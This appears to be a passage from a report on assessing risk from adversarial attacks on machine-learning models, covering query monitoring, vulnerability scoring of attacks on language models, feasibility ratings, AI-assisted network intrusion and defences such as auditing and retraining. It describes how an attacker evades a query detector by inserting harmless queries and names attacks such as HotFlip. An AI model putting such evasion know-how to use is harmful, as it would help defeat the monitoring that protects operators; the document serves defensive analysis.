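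It makes sense to assume the attacker has access when testing a model, and to estimate the likelihood of access when deciding what to buy. A worst-case test shows what happens if the other layers fail, which can't be learned if those layers stop the test early. Treating the worst case as the expected case would justify almost any expense. It can also lead people to reject useful but imperfect defences, which Eykholt and colleagues say has happened in their field. At two major security conferences in 2023, they counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences.

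An experiment by Eykholt and colleagues suggests that defenders do not entirely have to choose between robustness and ordinary controls. Someone who prepares an attack by querying a live model usually sends many nearly identical inputs, so the researchers added a detector that compared each new query with the previous 50. They then ran 100 attacks of each kind.

| Attack | Normal model, monitored | Robust model, monitored |
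|---|---|---|
| White-box | 41 of 100 succeeded | 7 of 100 |
| Black-box | 24 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

Without monitoring, every attack eventually succeeded, even on the robust model. Robust training and monitoring made each other more useful, because robust training made the attacker send more queries, which gave the detector more chances to flag the attack.

An attacker who knows about the detector can easily get round it. When the attacker sent more than 35 harmless queries between attempts, almost all attacks succeeded again, though they needed many more queries. Monitoring also doesn't detect an attacker who works on a copy of the model, and Eykholt and colleagues don't cover model theft. They found no false alarms among about 132,000 ordinary images and voice commands, but those came from research collections. Real customers sometimes send almost the same photograph twice, which could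 set off false alarms.

### Severity scores and feasibility ratings

An organisation with hundreds of flaws can't run this calculation for each one, so it sorts them by published scores. Spring and colleagues considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers, as software flaws do. An identifier would give researchers and operators a common name for a flaw and make cases such as Cylance's easier to find. It would also encourage people to score the flaw's severity, but when Spring and colleagues tried to score the general weakness, they got an implausible 10.0.

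In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) applied four scoring systems to 56 published attacks against language models. Eight of these were evasion attacks that alter a text. Under CVSS, five scored 7.5 and three scored 5.9. All eight were rated as working over a network, needing no privileges and damaging only integrity, so their ratings differed only in attack complexity.

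Identical scores can be justified, since similar attacks on the same product could be equally severe, but these ratings left out important differences in access. One of the eight, HotFlip, scored 7.5 even though it requires white-box access to calculate its changes from the model's inner workings. An attack based on misspellings scored 5.9 because the raters considered it more complex.

The raters were three language models, whose answers the researchers averaged and reviewed. The researchers first checked this method on nine software flaws with official scores, and most values matched. The largest scoring error came from a mistake about access. The models rated one flaw as requiring no privileges, but it was officially rated as requiring high privileges. That difference alone raises the CVSS score from 7.2 to 9.8.

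Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that more general factors separate attacks better. Under a system from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, scores for the eight evasion attacks did range from 2.0 to 3.5. But varied scores aren't necessarily accurate. When one language model rated another group of attacks, it gave two of them the same ratings until the researchers asked for distinct ones. It then changed several numbers, so some of the variety may have come from the request.

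Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, instead rate the system around the model. An assessor scores each control from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong), based on evidence in the project's files. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level for each attack technique in MITRE's catalogue. If any core protection against a technique is missing, feasibility is 3, the highest level, however good the other protections are. Feasibility is 0 only if every core protection is strong and the supporting ones are adequate.

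The researchers state that feasibility is not a probability. They assume that the attacker already has the necessary position, as a supplier, a user of the service or an insider, and can try as often as they like. Their rating therefore helps estimate the second factor in the three-factor formula, but not the first, which is the chance of access. An organisation that multiplied the rating by the harm to calculate risk would leave out that first factor.

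Huang and colleagues tested the method on five open-source projects and 54 techniques, then recalculated the ratings as if each project had raised as many as eight controls to full strength. The total of the ratings fell by between 7% and 18% in every project, but the worst rating didn't change in any of them. They explain that other controls were still missing. The improved controls did not include access control, query limits or abuse detection, so a project's total could improve while its classifier remained just as easy for an attacker with access to fool.

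The rules always give the same answer for the same scores, but people assign the scores. When two assessors scored 15 controls on each of two projects, they agreed exactly on 60% of the 30 scores and were within one level on 96.7%. A one-level difference can matter, because a score of 0 for a core protection raises feasibility to the maximum, but a score of 1 does not. The method also counts a control as missing if the project's public files don't mention it, so a company that limits queries on its own servers could score 0 for that control.

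*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft open for comment from 9 November to 18 December 2026, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences. Shared terms would help assessors record which access an attack needs, including the white-box access that HotFlip's CVSS rating didn't show. Assessors would still have to estimate how often attackers get that access on a particular system.

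### When access gets easier

That estimate can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. If AI tools can find and combine the steps of a break-in, attackers who once lacked the skill or time may get access. The robust model becomes worthwhile once 3.3% of would-be attackers get in. If 1% get in today and that share doubles every year, it will pass the threshold in a little under two years. If it doubles every six months, it will take about ten months, which may be less time than the organisation needs to build the model. These rates are illustrative, but they show why an assessment should include a date for its next review.

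Easier break-ins could help attackers take over accounts, gain administrator rights or reach a position on a network. They do little for an attacker who needs physical access to a particular person's laptop. They also don't change much for a mail filter or a street-facing camera, which strangers could already reach. The estimates that most need review are those for systems such as hospital archives, where getting onto the network has been the attacker's main obstacle.

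Easier access doesn't raise the value of a robust model in the same proportion, because intruders can also use that access for other attacks. If AI tools let twice as many people into a hospital network, many of the intruders will probably encrypt its files for ransom and never alter a scan. The total expected loss could double while the part from misread scans barely rises.

Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test how well AI systems attack networks without human help. An assessor using such a result should find out how the test network differed from a real one, including whether anyone was defending it, whether the AI system started with a foothold inside or lost anything by setting off alarms, and whether the designers had planted a route to the target. If they had, success shows that the system can follow a chain of weaknesses, but not how often real networks contain one. When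 successive systems face the same test, the results are better evidence of a change in attackers' ability than of the chance that an attacker will gain access to any one organisation.

### Restricting predictions, auditing them and retraining

Raff and colleagues propose three general defenses against evasion that don't require a robust model. Each lowers a different part of the estimate, and one also helps measure it.

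The first is to restrict who gets predictions and when. A company can require users to register with a payment card or a cryptographic key before they use the model. Raff and colleagues add that getting past the barrier should take more effort or risk than attacking the model itself. A card requirement may discourage a curious student but does little against criminals who already trade in stolen cards. Raff and colleagues also count hand-written rules as a restriction, if an attacker can't easily satisfy the rule and fool the model with the same input. A rule that no new customer may move more than a fixed sum in a day meets that condition, because altering the input doesn't change the age of the account or the limit.

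The second measure is to audit a random sample of predictions against trusted labels, which experts assign with more care than the model's normal operation allows. Raff and colleagues recommend this to everyone, whether or not they fear an attack, because it puts a probable ceiling on *p*. If an audit of *n* randomly chosen predictions finds no attacks, then with 95% confidence the true share is below about

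3 / *n*

An audit of 300 predictions that finds no attacks therefore puts the share below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.05%, the figure in the access example, the auditors would need to check about 6,000 predictions and find no attacks. Checking that many may be affordable for spam but far too expensive for CT scans.

The ceiling holds only for attacks that the auditors can recognise. A model that is 95% accurate would make about 15 ordinary mistakes in a sample of 300, so auditors have to investigate each wrong prediction before they can say whether somebody caused it. They can also miss an attack when the label is right, as with a replayed face, or when the fake fools the expert too, as with an altered CT scan. In such cases the audit also has to check where the input came from.

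Raff and colleagues suggest looking at users as well as individual predictions. Their example is a customer of a translation service who appears to live in France but translates between many pairs of languages, none of which includes French. That customer may be copying the model, but could also be a legitimate translation business, so it is better to ask about the activity than to close the account.

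The third measure is to retrain the model often enough that prepared attacks stop working. How much this helps depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose an attacker starts work on the day a new version appears, needs *d* days to prepare, and has to start over when the next version replaces it after *T* days. The attack is then usable for a fraction 1 − *d*/*T* of the time. Cylance's attackers needed about a week, so their attack would have been usable about 92% of the time with quarterly retraining, 30% with retraining every ten days, and never with weekly retraining.

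In practice the attacker loses less than that, because some inputs that fool one version of a model also fool the next, and an attacker who has done the work once is usually faster the second time. Retraining protects more when the new version differs substantially from the old one, for instance by using different features. Robust training adds to the cost of every retraining, so an organisation with a fixed budget may have to choose between a robust model it seldom replaces and an ordinary one it replaces often.
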